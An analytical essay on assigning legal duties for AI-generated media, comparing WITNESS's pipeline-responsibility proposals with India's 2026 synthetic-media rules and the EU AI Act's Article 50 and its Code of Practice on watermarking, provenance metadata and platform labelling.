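One objection came from Gregory himself, who told the Senate that small companies, independent developers and open-source projects might not be able to build reliable invisible watermarks. Rules written around what the largest companies can do could then strengthen their dominance. Senator Ted Cruz similarly warned in his written questions that compliance would cost smaller firms disproportionately more.

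Gregory's solution was a shared standard that anyone could use. A small app built on a large company's model can also inherit that model's watermark, so the company does the work once for every product built on the model. This fails when the app runs on an open-weight model that has no lasting mark.

Besides marking, Gregory asks for outside audits and human rights impact assessments, which a free technical standard does not pay for. Strayer suggested lower requirements for small businesses and people who are only experimenting. That seems reasonable for audits, but a rule based on company size would work poorly for sexual deepfakes, because a tiny firm can run a website that harms thousands of people. The number of users and the type of content indicate risk better than the number of employees.

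### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome when many people contributed to it. Gregory's pipeline seems prone to this problem. If the mayor complains about the fake video, each party may have an excuse that is partly true. The model's developer says that the app should have blocked the request, and the app's owner says that the user broke its terms. The platform says that the clip arrived without a mark, and the news site says that the platform showed no warning.

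The danger is greatest if the law gives everyone the same general duty to prevent harm, since each company can then assume that another will act. Assigning each company its own task would reduce it. A developer would answer for a missing watermark, an app for accepting or refusing certain requests, and a platform for discarding a signal it received. A regulator could penalise any of these failures without deciding who caused the damage to the mayor. Gregory probably has something like this in mind, since he points to the Partnership on AI's breakdown of roles.

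Marks can also help show who was responsible. If the Biden recording had carried a readable mark, investigators could have started with the right company. Without a mark, they may not know which developer failed to add one.

Under the task-by-task approach, a victim still gets no compensation if everyone did what the law required. Legislators could close that gap by making one company pay for the harm and letting it recover the money from the others. But a company that expects to pay for harm its users cause has a strong reason to limit what they can do.

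### Caution and lawful users

Gregory and Vazquez Llorente feared that the AI Labeling Act, the US Senate bill they otherwise preferred, would lead companies to block satire altogether. The bill would require a label when an AI edit would "materially alter the meaning" of media for a reasonable person. Such an edit might last a second or two, or affect one corner of a real photograph. The two worried about this because in practice users would often judge whether an edit was material, while developers and providers would be liable if users judged wrongly.

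Broad labelling rules can also burden people who have done nothing deceptive. Szabo cited an Iowa bill that defined AI so broadly that a campaign might have to add a disclaimer to an automatically cropped photograph. The maximum penalty was 90 days in jail. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in a statement for the Senate hearing that consumers would tire of AI notices if nearly every product carried one. Gregory recognised the difficulty, mentioning people with dyslexia and non-native speakers who use AI to make their writing clearer.

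Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argued in August 2026 that marking at the source burdens lawful users and can expose journalists. Gregory's privacy conditions are meant to prevent this, and they reduce the risk. But even when a name is left out, a time, a place or a type of camera may be enough to identify a journalist's source.

Watermarks can have the same problem. According to Gregory and Vazquez Llorente, Stable Signature can trace an image to where it was created, even when a model has different versions. If a company gave each customer a separate version, the mark could lead back to the customer. That would help victims find the people who made sexual deepfakes of them, but also governments find the people who made satirical videos about their presidents. Legislators can limit the danger by requiring marks that identify the model but not the account, though some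 people who make harmful fakes would then be harder to find.

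## How the EU and India divided the duties

India and the European Union both brought rules on synthetic media into force in 2026. India placed most of the duties on the platforms that carry the media, while the EU placed most of them on the companies that make AI tools and the professionals who use them. WITNESS commented on drafts of both sets of rules while Gregory was its executive director, so it is fairly easy to see where each departs from his argument.

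### India's draft

In October 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology proposed changes to its IT Rules. The rules set out what intermediaries, such as social media platforms, must do to keep their "safe harbour", the legal protection against liability for what users post. The draft covered "synthetically generated information", meaning anything a computer had created or altered that reasonably appeared authentic.

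Any intermediary whose service let people make synthetic material would have to add a prominent label or identifier, covering at least 10% of a picture or playing during the first 10% of a recording. Large social media platforms would also have to ask users before each upload whether the material was synthetic, check the answers by technical means, and label any synthetic material. A platform that knowingly let unlabelled synthetic material through could lose its safe harbour.

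The ministry was responding to fabricated videos that influenced elections, fake recordings used for fraud and synthetic images that damaged people's reputations, according to *India's Draft SGI Rules* by DeepStrat, an Indian consultancy that objected to the draft. Working through intermediaries was also presumably faster than asking Parliament for a new AI law, because the ministry could amend the IT Rules, which rest on a statute from 2000 that already governs intermediaries.

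In the comments WITNESS (2025) sent the ministry on 6 November, Gregory said, "We cannot regulate AI by only regulating intermediaries," and called for accountability at every stage of the pipeline. His objection follows from the weakness of detection, since the draft made platforms responsible for judging unmarked clips.

WITNESS proposed replacement wording that would make developers, deployers and intermediaries share responsibility for provenance signals. Platforms would have to preserve and display the signals they received, but would not be liable if nobody earlier in the pipeline had attached any. This is the closest WITNESS has come to putting shared responsibility across the pipeline into legal language, and it is more specific than anything Gregory offered Congress in 2023.

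### India's final rules

The ministry issued the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. The table draws on WITNESS's comments on the draft and on WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026).

| Subject | October 2025 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Anything made or altered by computer that seems authentic | Audio and visual material, excluding routine edits such as colour correction |
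| Label | At least 10% of the picture or the first 10% of the audio | No 10% minimum |
| Embedded data | An identifier, as an alternative to a label | Permanent metadata with a unique identifier, where technically feasible |
| Large platforms | Ask users, check their answers, label | Much the same |
| Blocking before publication | Not included | Automated measures against synthetic material that breaks any Indian law |
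| Identifying users | Not included | Platforms may identify a user to someone who complains as a victim |

The ministry narrowed the definition and dropped the 10% rule, adopting two of WITNESS's five recommendations at least in part. It did not withdraw the automated checks, remove synthetic material from the provisions on unlawful content, or guarantee users notice and an appeal when a platform takes something down.

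Gregory acknowledged "genuine progress" but said the rules still needed "shared responsibility across the AI pipeline", along with open standards and safeguards for the people provenance is meant to serve. WITNESS's *Trust in What We See* (2026) notes that the rules contain India's first requirement for provenance metadata. But each company can design its own format, nobody has to sign the data cryptographically, and the identifier points to the intermediary's system instead of recording what the AI did. If a human rights group used AI to subtitle its footage, the metadata would tie the video to a platform without showing that only the subtitles came from AI.

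It isn't clear whether the rules reach toolmakers. They apply to an intermediary that offers a computer resource which "may enable, permit, or facilitate" synthetic media, and WITNESS concedes that this could cover AI developers. It expects the duty to fall on platforms in practice, because the underlying law is about intermediaries. Alimardani, Castellanos and Santos (2026), who all work for WITNESS, write more categorically in *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next* that developers have no corresponding duty. WITNESS's more cautious reading seems better. The app that made the mayor's clip might count as an intermediary if it runs as an online service, but a company that only licenses a model to the app would be harder to classify as one.

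Alimardani and colleagues call India the first country to make platforms' legal protection depend on whether their detection tools work. They also point out that a platform can lose its safe harbour for leaving up a fake but faces no penalty for removing a real video, so it has good reason to remove anything doubtful.

Short deadlines add to the pressure on platforms, which have three hours to obey a takedown order, or two for intimate images. The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026), an opinion article, argues that deadlines this short change how enforcement works even though the rules formally still depend on notices. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) says many agencies and state governments can send such notices through Sahyog, a Home Ministry portal, with little transparency. If the mayor really did take a bribe but persuaded one of those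 agencies that the video was fake, the video could disappear within hours, and the rules would give the person who posted it no right of appeal. WITNESS accepts that speed is justified for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images but objects to the same deadline for defamation.

Even a correct detection result can mislead. Alimardani and colleagues describe a blurry video from December 2025 of a protester facing security forces in Tehran. Someone sharpened the image with AI, and the Iranian authorities used the visible traces to dismiss the scene as fabricated, although independent fact-checkers had verified it. A detector would have correctly found that AI was involved, but viewers needed a record of the change and of the original.

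The same article compares India with China, where a mandatory national standard gives AI service providers labelling duties. China's approach is closer to a pipeline than India's, but China also requires real-name registration, which makes content traceable to a person. Dividing duties along the pipeline therefore does not protect privacy by itself, so Gregory's condition that provenance data leave out the maker's identity has to be a separate rule.

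### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system and place it on the market, and deployers, who use one under their own authority. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers must put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate, so that others can detect that it is AI-made. Deployers must label deepfakes so that people can notice the label without special tools. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

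If a political consultancy made the mayor's clip, the app's owner would have to mark it and the consultancy would have to label it. An obviously satirical clip would still need a disclosure, but the consultancy could place it where it wouldn't spoil the joke.

Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) attributes this delay to the AI Omnibus, the amending law that also banned nudification tools. National authorities do most of the enforcement. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

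People who make deepfakes for personal purposes are not deployers, even if they post them on social media. It is unclear how far this exemption goes. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, read the European Commission's draft guidelines as denying it to activity that affects public debate, such as sharing a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise policy. The Commission's summary of the guidelines does not mention this limit. The Commission approved the text of the guidelines on 20 July, but they apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

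Platforms that only carry other people's media are not deployers and fall mainly under the Digital Services Act, which sets procedures for removing illegal content and requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create. But a platform that runs its own image generator is also a provider and has to mark the images it generates.

The marking duty also doesn't cover a company that supplies only a foundation model. Other articles of the AI Act require developers of general-purpose models to document them, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads Article 50 as only encouraging them to build in marking. A company that sells both the model and the app has to mark the app's output. If different companies supply them, the duty falls on the app's owner, which may be much smaller. Gregory would have responsibility start with the model itself.

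### The Code of Practice

Article 50 does not specify how to mark anything. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, six independent experts appointed by the EU's AI Office, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary. According to a European Commission list (2026), 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, 103 of them the section for providers. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI, which makes Grok, or ElevenLabs, whose software someone used to imitate Joe Biden. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50, and must show the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

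Providers that sign must generally mark images, audio and video with both an imperceptible watermark and digitally signed metadata recording whether AI generated or manipulated the content. Together, these should survive ordinary handling such as compression, cropping and screenshots. Gregory asked for this combination in 2023.

Signatories must also offer a tool that checks for their own marks. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups can use it free and without volume limits, which should narrow the "detection equity" gap for marked material. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together so that fact-checkers do not have to try each one in turn.

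The Code and India's rules take nearly opposite positions on unmarked material. Bontcheva and colleagues made forensic detection optional because they did not consider it mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. India requires large platforms to verify users' declarations with technical tools, which for unmarked files are mostly forensic detectors.

### Why detailed provenance stayed optional

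The required metadata can be as simple as a flag that AI was involved. The Code encourages but does not require companies to add the name of the AI system, the time and the type of edit. Real street footage from which AI has erased a bystander could therefore carry much the same mark as a street scene generated entirely by AI.

The main reason seems to be legal. The European Commission says the Code adds no obligations to the Act, and Article 50 requires only that people be able to detect output as AI-generated or manipulated. The Commission also presents the Code as proportionate, with simpler compliance for small firms. This matters in practice because about half of the organisations that had signed by the end of July were small, young companies.

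Bruna Santos and Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS consider optional provenance the main gap in the Code's rules for providers. In *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect* (2026), they also argue that labels are easily lost when people edit and reshare content. In an unsigned statement, WITNESS (2026) makes similar points and calls mandatory provenance its clearest priority for the next version of the Code. The Commission has promised a review at least every two years.

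WITNESS had suggested a compromise in its comments on the second draft. Companies would have to record which tools and models they used and what operations those performed, but by default would leave out data that could identify a person. WITNESS argued that the draft confused these two kinds of information and so gave up useful information about machines to protect people. The compromise answers the privacy concern well but not the Commission's legal point. If the Commission is right about the Act, WITNESS would have to persuade EU legislators to change Article 50.

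### Open-weight models

The first draft of the Code suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training, according to *EU AI Act*, an article on the legal news site JD Supra. WITNESS urged the drafters to keep such a requirement. Under its proposal, the original developer would build in the mark, anyone who fine-tuned the model would preserve it where feasible, and sites that host models for download would check that it was still there. Gregory's 2023 lists had left out the hosting sites.

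The final Code encourages developers to build watermarks into their models but doesn't require it. Signatories must forbid users to tamper with metadata, but for open-source systems they need only say in the documentation that leaving it intact is good practice. Santos and Castellanos say this leaves a significant gap, since nobody can enforce marking once users have downloaded and altered a model. Their objection also applies to their own remedy, because users could alter a model with built-in marks too.

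They call the personal-use exemption the most consequential one because it removes the labelling duty from many of the most harmful deepfakes and shifts the burden to platforms. The exemption has less effect when someone uses a commercial app, since the provider must still mark the file even if the user never labels it. It matters a great deal with an unmarked open-weight model, because the file may then carry no signal at all.

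### Whether the signals reach viewers

In 2025 The Washington Post generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video tool, and confirmed that it carried Content Credentials. Its reporters then posted the video on eight platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube indicated that the video was AI-made, according to the Post's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

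This is one clip, but it is awkward for Gregory. He had criticised India because "provenance that doesn't travel across platforms isn't provenance", and the open standard he recommends had the same problem here. It worked when OpenAI attached the data, but the platforms then failed to preserve it.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger test of visible labels in 2025. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

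In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Results depended on the tool, the platform and the device used for the upload.

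IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item from OpenAI's models. But Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. IPTC, which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, notes that Meta marks these images with an IPTC standard. A shared standard therefore works only if other companies also read it.

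AI Forensics, a European research organisation, looked at AI images already appearing in search results. About half of those on TikTok had a label, compared with 23% on Instagram, although the Instagram sample was only 13 posts.

The companies' explanations show how they can use shared responsibility as an excuse. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times, quotes OpenAI as saying that dealing with deceptive videos "requires an ecosystem-wide effort" and reports Meta's statement that it could not always label every AI video. Both statements are true, and OpenAI's is close to Gregory's own argument. In these statements, neither company named a task it had failed to do.

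All of these upload tests came before Article 50 applied, so they can't show whether it works. Indicator reported on 12 August 2026 that it had found detection tools for six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of the tools. Many of the companies may still have been within the grace period.

The Code encourages, but does not require, signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. A clip could therefore leave the app with both required layers of marking and still reach viewers without a label.

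### Where the duties fall

India's rules place duties on platforms but give them few reliable signals for identifying AI content. The EU requires AI companies to mark their output but doesn't require platforms to show those marks. The two sets of rules may partly make up for each other, since a company that marks its output for Europe will probably do the same elsewhere, and Indian platforms could then check for the marks. WITNESS prefers California's AI Transparency Act, which it helped to shape, because the act gives provenance duties to AI developers, large platforms and camera makers.

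The table covers duties to mark, label, declare or check synthetic media.

| Stage | India | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model developers | None in practice, though the wording might reach some | Voluntary (documenting general-purpose models is binding) |
| Toolmakers | Binding if they count as intermediaries | Binding |
| Professional creators | Indirect: large platforms must ask them for a declaration | Binding for deepfakes |
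| Private creators | Indirect, as for professionals | None for personal use |
| Platforms | Binding | Voluntary (duties on illegal content and risk are binding under the Digital Services Act) |
| Audiences | None | None |
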